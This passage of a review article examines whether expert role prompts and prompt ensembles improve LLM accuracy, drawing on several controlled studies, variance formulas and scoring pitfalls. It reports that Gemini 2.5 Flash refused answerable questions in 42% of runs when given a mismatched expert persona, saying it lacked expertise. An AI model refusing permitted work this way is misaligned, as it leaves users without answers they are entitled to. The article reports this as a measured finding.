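# Role Prompts and Prompt Ensembles in Large Language Models: Effects on Accuracy and Variance

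## What role prompts and prompt ensembles are, and where variance comes from

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Its input is called the prompt, which can contain a question, instructions, worked examples or a document. A prompt often also includes a role prompt, or persona prompt, which gives the model an identity, such as a profession, a name or a level of education. "You are a physics expert" is an expert persona, a role prompt that describes the model as an expert, usually in the subject of the question.

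In a prompt ensemble, the user asks the model the same question with several prompts and combines the answers into one, instead of looking for one good prompt. People use both role prompts and prompt ensembles hoping to get more correct answers, because the words around a question can change the answer. To find out whether either method works, a researcher has to know how much the answers would vary without it.

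### One question, with and without a role

Chat systems take their input in labelled parts. The user message is what the person types. The system prompt is text that the product's developer places before it, and it applies to everything that follows. OpenAI calls this text the "developer message" and gives it priority over the user message, according to its *Prompt engineering* guide. Google calls it "system instructions", which the model processes before the prompt and which may include a role or persona, according to Google Cloud's *Use system instructions*. ChatGPT's default system prompt contains "You are a helpful assistant", according to *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), so many people have used a role prompt without writing one.

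A role can go in either part. Here is an invented exam question in three versions:

| Version | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| No role | Which of these contracts must normally be in writing? (A) a haircut (B) the sale of a house (C) a taxi ride (D) a day's bicycle hire |
| Expert role | You are a lawyer. Which of these contracts must normally be in writing? (A) … |
| Audience role | You are talking to a lawyer. Which of these contracts must normally be in writing? (A) … |

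The audience version gives an identity to the listener, not the model, but researchers often study it alongside the expert version. Zheng and colleagues based their experiment on these three patterns. They filled the blank with 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. They also repeated each role pattern with the word "Imagine" in front, to check that their results did not depend on the exact wording.

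### How the practice spread

ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and advice on how to prompt it appeared within weeks. In December, the developer Fatih Kadir Akın published a collection called Awesome ChatGPT Prompts on GitHub. Its best-known prompts began "I want you to act as", and one of them told the chatbot to act as a JavaScript console. Users have since given the collection more than 142,000 stars, according to the project's own account, *The History of Awesome ChatGPT Prompts* on prompts.chat.

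*A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (2023) describes a "persona pattern", which tells the model to act as persona X and provide the outputs that persona X would create. The rationale is that users may not know which details a task calls for, but they do know what sort of person they would normally ask, so someone who wants a code review can ask the model to act as a security reviewer. This doesn't imply that the model will know more. At the end of the same year, Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen published 26 principles for writing prompts in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need* (2023), including assigning a role (number 16), naming the audience (number 2), offering the model a tip and warning it of penalties. They reported that prompts following the principles improved the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by 36.4% on questions they had written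 themselves. That figure is an average over the principles, so it doesn't show how much a role contributes.

The companies that sell the models made stronger claims. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told users that a suitable role could significantly improve performance on complex mathematics and code. Its evidence in *Give Claude a role* was a riddle about ducks, with one printed answer for a prompt without a role and one for a prompt that began "You are a master logic bot". In late 2025 Anthropic still listed "Enhanced accuracy" as the first benefit, with legal analysis and financial modelling as the new examples. Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, recommends a role because it "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", and the advice on roles no longer includes the claim about accuracy.

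Other vendors recommend roles too. Google Cloud lists "Assign a role" among its best practices, with a math tutor as the example, but on the same page advises users to delete flattery and emotional pressure because these no longer help. OpenAI suggests opening a developer message with a section headed "Identity", and one of its sample prompts begins "You are a world class web developer". Microsoft's *Optimize model output with prompt engineering* uses the persona of a seasoned marketing professional for writing a one-sentence product description.

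Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, collected examples of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI advising users to give models expert roles, such as "You are an expert AI tax analyst". They describe the reasoning as statistical: expert-sounding text in the training data appears alongside approaches that tend to give correct answers, so an expert-sounding prompt should elicit those approaches. Schulhoff (2024), in *Is Role Prompting Effective?*, disputes the popular belief that role prompts improve results, citing the stock example of adding "Math Professor" to get better mathematics.

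Hardly anybody doubts that a role changes the tone, style and focus of a model's answers. Controlled tests of expert personas on factual questions have mostly not supported the further claim that a role makes answers correct more often.

### What a controlled comparison needs

Measuring the effect of a role requires a no-role baseline with the same question and settings but without the role text. The legal example in Anthropic's late-2025 guide lacks such a baseline. It compares a plain request to analyse a licensing agreement with one addressed to the General Counsel of a Fortune 500 company, but the second prompt also mentions that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion. The second answer is much sharper, but the comparison can't show whether the job title or the extra information made the difference.

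Even careful studies use different baselines. Basil and colleagues kept the system prompt "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly" in all their conditions, so their baseline already includes a mild persona and their results measure what an expert title adds to it. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used two baselines, one with no persona and one with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". They included the paraphrases because any change of wording shifts a model's answers somewhat, so a shift can be attributed to a persona only if it is larger than rewording alone produces.

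Temperature also affects variance. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one. Temperature controls how random this pick is. Near zero, the software takes the most likely word almost every time, so repeated runs give nearly the same answer. At 1.0, the same prompt can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next, so Basil and colleagues, who used this value, ran each question 25 times per prompt. A temperature of zero makes answers more consistent, but it doesn't make the model more certain. A model that favors one option over another by 51 to 49 will give the first almost every time. Scores can also still vary at temperature zero. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which the computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations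 in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at this setting.

Combining answers usually means a majority vote, which takes the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes. If five prompts return B, B, A, C and B, the combined answer is B. Self-consistency applies the same vote to several runs of one prompt, at a temperature above zero so that the model's reasoning differs between runs. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of prompting techniques, classifies self-consistency as a kind of ensembling. Here "prompt ensemble" refers only to combining answers from different prompts, because whether different prompts add anything to repeated runs of one prompt is a separate question.

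Schulhoff and colleagues describe prompt engineering as a loop of running a prompt on a set of questions, scoring the answers, and changing the prompt. The questions used to compare and choose prompts are the development set. Each pass fits the prompt a little more closely to those questions, so the chosen prompt needs a fresh score on a held-out set of questions that played no part in the choice.

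### The tests that recur

Most of the studies use questions with known answers from a handful of public tests:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding): four-option questions on subjects from the natural and social sciences to business and law.
- MMLU-Pro: a harder relative of MMLU, with ten options per question and so fewer lucky guesses.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which, as Basil and colleagues note, people with PhDs in the field score 65%.
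- GSM8K: grade-school arithmetic word problems, for which the model must produce a number instead of choosing an option.
- AQuA-RAT: algebra word problems with five options, published with written-out solutions.

### Three sources of variation

A model's score on such a test can move because different questions came up, because the prompt changed, or because the random draws fell differently. The last two have names, prompt-to-prompt variance and run-to-run variance. A small invented example shows why it pays to keep them apart. One model answers three questions under two prompts, three times each:

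| | No role (runs 1, 2, 3) | Expert persona (runs 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right, right, right | wrong, wrong, wrong |
| Question 2 | right, right, wrong | right, wrong, right |
| Question 3 | wrong, wrong, wrong | right, right, right |
| Total | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Both prompts score 56%, so the totals don't show that the persona reversed the outcome on two questions out of three.

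The variance of all 18 results is their average squared distance from the mean, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Run-to-run differences, all on question 2, make up 30% of it. Differences in difficulty between the questions, averaged over both prompts, make up 2.5%. The two prompts have the same average, so the difference between them contributes nothing. The remaining 67.5% is interaction, meaning that each prompt suits different questions. Real results can also show interaction. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness to the model helped on some questions and hurt on others, and that it was hard to know in advance which.

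Messing gives a formula for how these pieces feed into the uncertainty of an average score. Reduced to one model at one temperature, with N questions, V prompts and R runs of each combination, it is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

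Each σ² is the variance from one source. Adding runs shrinks only the last term. Adding questions shrinks every term except the prompt variance, so a researcher who tests a single wording of "You are an expert" on ten thousand questions still knows little about expert personas in general.

On MMLU, Messing traced about 80% of the variance in the average score to the choice of questions and only 2.7% to prompt wording and its interactions. Accuracy across four wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that prompt changes that preserve meaning can account for up to half of a model's variance. Their figure is higher partly because their changes were harsher, including typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases and added personas. The studies also measure different things. Messing measures how far the average moves, so a question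 gained cancels a question lost, while Romanou and colleagues count every flip on an individual question. Their method would put the prompt's share in the invented table at 97.5%, because it also includes the interaction and the run-to-run noise. They ran each version only once and could not separate out that noise, so they treat their figure as an upper bound. The average is the better measure of whether a role raises a score. Flips matter more for prompt ensembles, which can gain only where prompts fail on different questions.

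Repeating runs is the easiest remedy and the most limited. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) covers 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Treating a model's five runs as 495 separate results makes the margin of error, at the median, about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, because repeated attempts at one problem give little information about performance on others. For a claim about those 99 problems alone, it makes the margin almost twice as wide as it should be. In Messing's comparison on MMLU, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from using the same number of calls first on new questions and then on new prompt wordings.

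Run-to-run noise is not always small. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable reasoning methods are, repeats explain about 1% of the variance, but that term appears to capture only whether one whole run beat another. A random change in the result on a single question would fall into the roughly one quarter of the variance that is unexplained. The task matters as well. For creative writing tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that the prompt explains 36% of the variance in originality but 4% in fluency, while the share from repeated sampling goes from 11% to 34%.

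## Expert roles compared with no role on questions with known answers

The best-known early evidence that expert roles improve accuracy came from arithmetic and logic puzzles. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, gave roles to a June 2023 version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) and reported higher accuracy on ten of twelve tests. Larger experiments since then have mostly found no gain, but a 2026 study of 20 models again found large gains. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team put in its prompts, how it read the answers and which results it chose to report.

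### The 2023 gains on word problems and puzzles

Kong and colleagues put the role into a short conversation that came before the question. For arithmetic, they told ChatGPT that it was an excellent math teacher who always taught problems correctly, and that the user was one of its students. They sent this message several times and kept the reply that was most in character, a cheerful paragraph offering help. They then placed both the message and the reply in front of every test question, so that the model appeared to have already accepted the role. The temperature was zero. These are six of the twelve results, as percentages of right answers:

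| Test | No role | "Let's think step by step" | Role conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| Joining the last letters of several words | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Tracking a coin that people may flip | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |

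On the two tests without a gain, ChatGPT already scored above 97%.

The middle column shows a rival method, which adds a sentence prompting the model to write out its reasoning. The gains are largest on the letter, coin and swapping tasks, the three on which ChatGPT tended to answer without any working when given only the question. Both methods made it show its steps. Kong and colleagues concluded that the role indirectly triggered step-by-step reasoning, an explanation that doesn't require any expertise. Some of their roles weren't experts at all. For the coin task the model played a coin that always knows which side is up, and for the swapping task it played a recorder who would "fully record the whole process", which amounts to an instruction to keep a log.

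"Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting" also tested eight roles on AQuA-RAT. The math teacher role scored 63.8% and the mathematician 60.2%, but the police officer and the farmer each scored 59.8%. The doctor (56.3%) and the writer (55.5%) also beat the no-role baseline of 53.5%, while the careless student (51.6%) and the "math rookie" (45.3%) fell below it. The farmer role gained about 6 points over the baseline, compared with about 10 for the math teacher, so something in the conversational set-up helped, and mathematical expertise added at most 4 points.

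Accuracy also depended on the exact wording. "From now on, you are a math teacher" in a single message scored 57.1%. Adding praise for the teacher and a student to teach raised this to 60.2%, and using the two-message conversation raised it to 61.4%. One more sentence in the model's reply, inviting the student to explore the wonders of mathematics, added the last 2.4 points. AQuA-RAT has 254 test questions, so the plain role gained nine correct answers over no role, and the added sentence gained six. The researchers compared these prompts on the same questions they used for their headline figure, so some of the ten-point gain may come from choosing the prompt that happened to score best on those questions.

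### Many roles on thousands of questions

In *Evaluating Persona Prompting for Question Answering Tasks*, Olea, Tucker and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with no persona, with a fixed persona (an "incredibly intelligent researcher") and with an expert that the model invented for each question. GPT-4 scored 94% on grade-school science questions in all three conditions, and 92%, 91% and 91% on MMLU. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 73% with no persona, 79% with the fixed one and 71% with the invented experts. The researchers drew a new random sample of questions for each prompt, often only 200, so part of that spread may be due to some samples being easier than others. The invented experts earned higher marks on open-ended questions, which GPT-4 graded.

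Zheng and colleagues ran a much larger test. They gave 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects to nine open models from four families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered every question under each of their 162 roles in four wordings, giving more than 1.5 million answers per model.

The paper used a mixed-effects regression to estimate how far each role moved accuracy from the no-role baseline. The regression gave each model its own starting level, so that strong and weak models could contribute to the same estimate. In the paper's revised 2024 version, even the best of the 162 roles was not significantly better than no role. Some were worse, such as "ecologist" for the Mistral model. Neither the 7-billion nor the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 showed a significant change in accuracy with any role.

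They also checked whether the role's subject should match the question's. Matching roles scored 0.4 percentage points higher than non-matching ones, which is about ten questions out of 2,410. With so many answers, even a difference that small is statistically significant. But this compares roles only with each other, so a lawyer role may beat a doctor role on law questions and still do no better than no role.

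Some answers changed from wrong to right under particular roles, but Zheng and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which role would help. Their experiment covered only one test and no commercial models.

### Matching experts, mismatched experts and toddlers

Basil and colleagues partly filled that gap in December 2025 by testing six commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used all of GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU-Pro questions from engineering, law and chemistry, which they chose because models scored somewhat lower in those subjects and so had more room to improve. They ran each prompt 25 times per question, collecting 4,950 answers per prompt from each model on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

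The eight expert personas covered fields from physics to history, and each prompt began "You are a world-class expert in" followed by the field. Three more personas described people with little knowledge: a layperson with no training in the subject, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline on any model. The only significant gain came from the young child persona on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 9.8 percentage points above the baseline. The 95% interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well, was 2.9 to 16.4 points. It's hard to believe that a child persona improves answers to chemistry questions, and among this many comparisons, some will look significant by luck. Basil and colleagues treat the result as a quirk of that model.

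Results on MMLU-Pro were similar. On five of the six models, no expert persona produced a significant gain, and the researchers found nine significant losses.

The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, where all five expert personas did better than the baseline. The engineering expert gained 8.9 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 14.8. This is the study's best evidence for expert roles, and random variation in the model's answers is an unlikely explanation because each question was run 25 times. However, all five gains are measured against the same baseline, so if the model did unusually badly on questions without a persona, all five would be inflated. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next model in the family, showed no such gain.

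The researchers then grouped the experts by how close their field was to the question's. A physics question might go to a physics expert, a mathematics expert (a neighboring field), or an economics expert (an unrelated field). On GPQA Diamond, none of the three types did significantly better than the baseline.

Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined to answer when given an expert persona from the wrong field, typically explaining that it lacked the expertise. It refused in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question, or 42% of the time. Since a refusal can't be a right answer, a mismatched persona can lower the score even if the model knows the answer. This is probably the study's most practical finding for anyone who builds a product around a fixed expert role, because users don't always keep to one subject.

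Personas that claimed ignorance lowered scores more consistently. All three lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler also lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and the layperson lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score. A model can easily act as if it knows less than it does, but acting as an expert doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

### A 2,500-word job description

A one-line role contains little information, so a detailed one might do better. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, evaluated a public collection of 503 profession profiles. Each begins with a role sentence such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician" and then describes the profession's methods, software, common mistakes and reporting standards. The median profile is about 2,500 words long.

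Kassis matched 100 of the profiles to 4,531 science questions and put each question to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash under five system prompts:

- **Baseline:** "You are a helpful assistant."
- **Role sentence:** only the opening sentence of the matching profile.
- **General guide:** a long document on scientific rigor that mentions no particular field.
- **Unrelated profile:** a full profile of similar length from another domain, such as a hydrologist for an aeronautics question.
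- **Matching profile:** the full profile for the question's own field.

The design is useful because it compares the matching profile with the general guide and the unrelated profile. If a long prompt helps only because it is long or asks the model to be careful, those two should help as much as the matching profile.

All five conditions had valid answers for 4,488 questions, with these percentages right:

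| Test | Baseline | Role sentence | General guide | Unrelated profile | Matching profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, 40 fields) | 71.4 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science questions) | 42.1 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 42.9 | 41.3 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 66.8 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 92.2 |
| SciKnowEval (four sciences) | 86.1 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
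| ClimaQA (climate science) | 82.4 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| BioProBench: questions on lab protocols | 76.0 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| BioProBench: spotting errors | 70.2 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 68.9 |
| BioProBench: ordering steps | 66.3 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 65.6 | 66.0 |

The matching profile scored an average of 0.6 points below the baseline over the nine tests, with an interval from −1.5 to +0.2. It scored 0.5 points below its own first sentence used alone and 0.3 points below the unrelated profile. The role sentence alone, the ordinary kind of role prompt, scored above the baseline on four tests and below it on five. After correction for multiple comparisons, the matching profile did not differ significantly from any of the other four prompts on any test.

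With the profile, the model's output, including hidden reasoning, was 1.5 to 2.3 times the baseline's, and each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. On a set of 280 SuperGPQA questions that Kassis ran three times, the median amount of reasoning more than doubled, but the profile's advantage was only 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 points. More reasoning may well have been what helped ChatGPT in 2023, but it barely helped here.

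The profile lowered accuracy on longer tasks. Kassis gave the model 60 bioinformatics problems with data files and analysis tools, and ran each problem three times. The model solved 56.7% with the baseline prompt and 46.7% with the bioinformatician profile, a loss of 10.0 points with an interval from −16.7 to −3.3. Each attempt was limited to 35 minutes and 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The software sent the whole profile again at every step, which used up the tokens faster. With the profile, 88 of 180 attempts hit a limit, compared with 61 for the baseline. In the first run, the attempts that finished in time had nearly the same success rate under both prompts, about 88%. This suggests that the length of the profile caused much of the loss, though it doesn't prove that the model reasoned equally well, since the prompt affects which attempts finish.

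Kassis works for K-Dense, which produced the profiles, so the result goes against the company's interest. However, the answers and scoring code are not public, so outsiders cannot recheck the numbers.

### How connection errors can look like expertise

Kassis's experiment also came close to producing a large false gain. The questions reached Gemini through an online service, and on the first attempt many calls failed with a provider error before any answer came back. For some reason short prompts failed much more often than long ones. Here is what happened on the first pass through 1,200 SuperGPQA questions:

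| Prompt | Failed calls | Right answers | Score if a failed call counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 335 | 648 | 54.0% |
| Role sentence | 172 | 764 | 63.7% |
| General guide | 14 | 866 | 72.2% |
| Unrelated profile | 8 | 863 | 71.9% |
| Matching profile | 14 | 859 | 71.6% |

When failed calls were not retried and missing answers counted as wrong, a single role sentence appeared to add almost 10 points and a full expert profile 17.6. After retries, the gap between the baseline and the matching profile shrank to 0.8 points. Before retries, even an unrelated hydrologist's profile appeared to add 18 points on aeronautics questions, which its content can't explain. Long prompts got through more often than short ones. Kassis could not establish why, but suggests that their length may change how the service handles requests under heavy load.

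Failed calls and answers that the scoring program can't read are easy to miss because they end up in the same column as wrong answers.

### A study with gains of up to 44 points

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report much better results for roles in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested five OpenAI models and 15 smaller open models on seven tests of arithmetic, common sense and reading. Their prompt says "You are an expert [Role]" and then tells the model to use that expertise to think step by step. They used eight roles, including mathematician, physician, literacy specialist and software developer, and placed the prompt before the question, after it, or split around it. The two baselines were the plain question and the question followed by "Let's think step by step". The role prompt beat the better baseline in about two-thirds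 of the pairings of model and test.

The 44-point gain comes from Gemma3-12b, an open Google model, on AQuA-RAT. It scored 20.9% with no role, 23.2% with the step-by-step sentence and 67.3% as an expert software developer. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%. Without a role, the same model scored 86.2% on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K, so it can probably do some algebra.

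A more likely explanation is that the scoring program often misread the no-role answers. Khan and colleagues say that it takes the first text that looks like a valid answer, which for AQuA-RAT means a capital letter from A to E. If a model goes through the options in order before deciding, such a program would record "A" whatever the model concludes. A role can therefore change the score by changing the layout of the answer, even if the mathematics stays the same.

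Their own results on MATH, a set of competition problems, support this. For that test they added instructions on answer format. Gemma3-12b scored 86.1% on algebra with no role and 86.6% with one. Adding a role raised its score by 11 points on intermediate algebra but lowered it by 7 on number theory, compared with the plain question. With a role, GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study, beat the better of its baselines on three of the seven topics, by at most 2.3 points.

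Misreading can't explain the whole effect, because on the one AQuA-RAT question that Khan and colleagues print in full, Gemma3-12b actually gives the wrong option without the role and the right one with it.

Other low scores in their tables also look like the result of broken runs, unreadable answers or misprints rather than ignorance. GPT-4o scored about 90% on a high-school reading test but 7.15% in one version of the mathematician role. Qwen2.5-14b scored 0.61% on GSM8K as a physicist and about 87% as a mathematician. In a test of unsuitable roles, Gemma2-9b scored 3.9% on AQuA-RAT as a poet, far below what guessing would give. Khan and colleagues take the poet's failure as evidence that a role must suit the task, but on both OpenAI models in that comparison, the politician role scored slightly higher on AQuA-RAT than the best expert role.

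All the open models were small, and most were compressed to about four bits per parameter. Compression can make a model less accurate and its answers messier. It can't by itself create a gap between results with and without the role, since the model was equally compressed in both cases, but it may make the output more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

### Choosing the best role after seeing the scores

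The main tables in Khan and colleagues' paper show only the best combination of role and position for each model and test. The researchers tried all 24 combinations on three small OpenAI models and up to six on each open model, which they asked to pick its two favorite roles from the list. Each baseline had one attempt. Reporting only the best combination produces a gain even when roles have no effect, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to beat a single one. It also hides scoring failures in the role prompts, since those results drop out of the table, while leaving any failures in the baselines.

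The paper's appendix lists all 24 scores for the three OpenAI models, so it's possible to see what a typical role did. On AQuA-RAT, averaging them gives:

| Model | No role | Step by step | Average of 24 role prompts | Best of 24 role prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 69.3 | 73.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76.0 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 78.0 |

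On GPT-4.1-nano, 23 of the 24 role prompts did worse than no role, and the average role prompt scored nine points lower. The main table shows the role two points ahead, a result that comes from the one remaining prompt, which introduced an expert physician before the question. When the same role came after the question, the score was 52.4%.

The mathematician is the obvious role for algebra, but its average across three positions was below both baselines on all three models. The literacy specialist did best on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. It's hard to see why expertise in reading would help most with algebra, so the roles' expertise probably doesn't explain these differences.

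Choosing the highest-scoring prompt also distorts the follow-up experiments. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered the score in all 18 combinations of model and test, which Khan and colleagues read as a sign that the word "expert" matters. It may, but they had chosen the original prompt because it scored highest on the same questions, so almost any change to it would tend to lower its score.

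Some gains remain after averaging across roles. On GPT-4o-mini, 20 of the 24 role prompts beat the step-by-step baseline on AQuA-RAT. On 1,000 trivia questions, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 84.0% across its 24 role prompts, compared with 82.8% for the better baseline. This 12-question gain comes from one run of each prompt, without a significance test.

The losses were large too, mostly on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science and common sense. Phi4-14b, a Microsoft model, scored 73.2% with no role, 64.6% with the step-by-step sentence and 40.0% with the role. A better role prompt in the appendix scored 52.6%, so the main table overstates this loss. Gemma2-9b scored 88.6%, 47.6% and 36.8% with the same three prompts. Even with the best role, 14 of the 20 models scored lower on OpenBookQA than with the plain question. Khan and colleagues suspect that the losses came from the instruction to think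 step by step, which had already hurt many of the models without any role. When an instruction makes a model write more, a first-letter rule has more chances to pick the wrong letter, so the losses may be as unreliable as the gains.

### What separates the positive studies from the null ones

The studies differ most clearly in when the researchers chose the prompt. Kassis decided on the profiles, and which profile to use for which question, before the main runs. Basil and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues reported results for all their personas, including the ones that failed. The large gains in the other two studies came from prompts selected because they scored best on the test questions. In the 2023 study, the plain prompt "you are a math teacher" gained 3.6 points on AQuA-RAT, and the best-scoring conversation gained 10.3.

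Answer format can also affect scores. Kassis told the model in every prompt, in the same words, to finish with a line giving its answer, so a role could do little to affect whether the scoring program could read it. At most 2.3% of the answers on any test were unreadable. Khan and colleagues' AQuA-RAT questions had no such instruction, so a role could change both the reasoning and whether the program could read the answer, and a difference in score could come from either.

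The positive studies also combined the role with other instructions. Khan and colleagues' role prompt asks for step-by-step thinking, and several of the 2023 roles describe how to do the task. These instructions help most on puzzles that a model gets wrong by answering too fast, and with models that don't reason unless asked. Most questions in the null studies test subject knowledge, and more reasoning steps can't supply a missing fact. Khan and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length before answering. Basil and colleagues included some, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, and found no reliable gain from expert personas on those either.

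None of this explains the result for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better on MMLU-Pro with all five of Basil and colleagues' expert personas. They wrote the personas without tuning them on the test and ran every question 25 times. An expert role may help some models, but a user would have to test for it, because this result didn't carry over even to the model's successor.

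## How persona details, task type and model training change the effect

An average over many roles, tasks and models can hide gains and losses that cancel out. To separate these effects, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, first considered what a role should do and reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve results. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI models, and some had no baseline without a role. The researchers then tested nine open models from 2024, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, from three families (Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). At temperature zero, the models answered 21,575 questions from 27 tasks, including GSM8K, 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, seven kinds of competition mathematics and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

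### Three requirements for a role prompt

Let M(p, T) be a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) its accuracy with no persona. *Expertise advantage* compares an expert in the task's subject with no role:

$$\text{Advantage}(T) = M(\text{expert}, T) - M(\varnothing, T)$$

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ask only that an expert persona not lower a model's performance, since a good model should do its best without one.

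*Robustness* concerns details that have no bearing on the task, such as a name. It records the result for the worst of them:

$$\text{Robustness}(T) = \min_{p \,\in\, \text{irrelevant personas}} \left[ M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T) \right]$$

The ideal value is zero.

*Fidelity* concerns details that should matter, such as education. The researchers write down the order they expect, from the least educated persona to the most, and compare it with the order of the actual scores:

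$$\text{Fidelity} = \tau(\text{expected order}, \text{observed order})$$

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the expected order is primary school, high school, graduate, but the high-school persona scores lowest and the primary-school persona second lowest. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3.

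### Experts, names and favorite colors

The researchers wrote one expert persona per task by hand. They also used Gemma-2-27B to generate three expert personas for each question, one broad ("expert in history"), one focused ("expert in ancient history") and one niche ("expert in Minoan civilization").

Expert personas usually changed nothing or helped. They significantly hurt performance on 0% to 22% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B with focused experts had the best results, gaining on 10 of the 27 tasks and losing on none. Gemma-2-27B with niche experts had the worst, gaining on three and losing on six. No model did worse on history questions with an expert persona, and none did better on physics or engineering questions.

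Averaged over all models and tasks, the focused and niche experts produced significant gains, while the broad and handwritten ones did not. The gains may come from the more detailed roles, but they may also come from hints, because Gemma wrote the focused and niche descriptions after reading the question. For a problem about two colliding carts, one sample persona is an expert in elastic collisions, which names the physics to apply. Another sample question comes with a passage that credits a famous song to the wrong singer, and the answer counted as correct is the one in the passage. The sample niche persona for that question is an expert in applying information from such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which tells the model how to answer. The experiment had no condition that gave the hint without the role.

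Irrelevant persona details often lowered scores. The researchers tried 12 names ("Your name is Kai") and six favorite colors. Scores changed significantly on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model. Most of the changes were drops, the largest of almost 30 percentage points. Bigger models were no steadier than small ones, and the 59% figure comes from both Llama-3.1-70B with colors and Llama-3.1-8B with names.

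Part of this comes from taking the worst case. If no name had any effect, the worst of 12 independent names would look significantly harmful on about a quarter of the tasks at the 5% threshold. The actual names share the same questions and baseline, so the false alarm rate is lower, and a regression that averaged over all the names and colors also found a significant loss. The effect is probably real, though smaller than the worst cases suggest. A drop of almost 30 points from a favorite color is hard to explain as worse reasoning. The researchers' program extracted answers by matching text patterns, so some of the drop may come from misread answers, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

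More educated personas tended to perform slightly better, as expected. Each step from "uneducated" to graduate level added 0.7 points on average, although the graduate persona did not fit this trend. Each step from broad to niche expertise added 0.8 points, and each step from an unrelated field toward the task's own field added 0.2. On most tasks, expert personas in the task's own field, a neighboring field and an unrelated field performed about equally well.

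Zheng and colleagues looked at other details of the 162 roles in their MMLU experiment. Prompts that described the listener ("You are talking to a lawyer") did slightly better than prompts that described the model. Gender-neutral words for family members and partners did better than gendered ones. The share of men in an occupation did not predict accuracy. The first two differences were statistically significant but too small to be useful.

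Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three ways to make models ignore irrelevant details:

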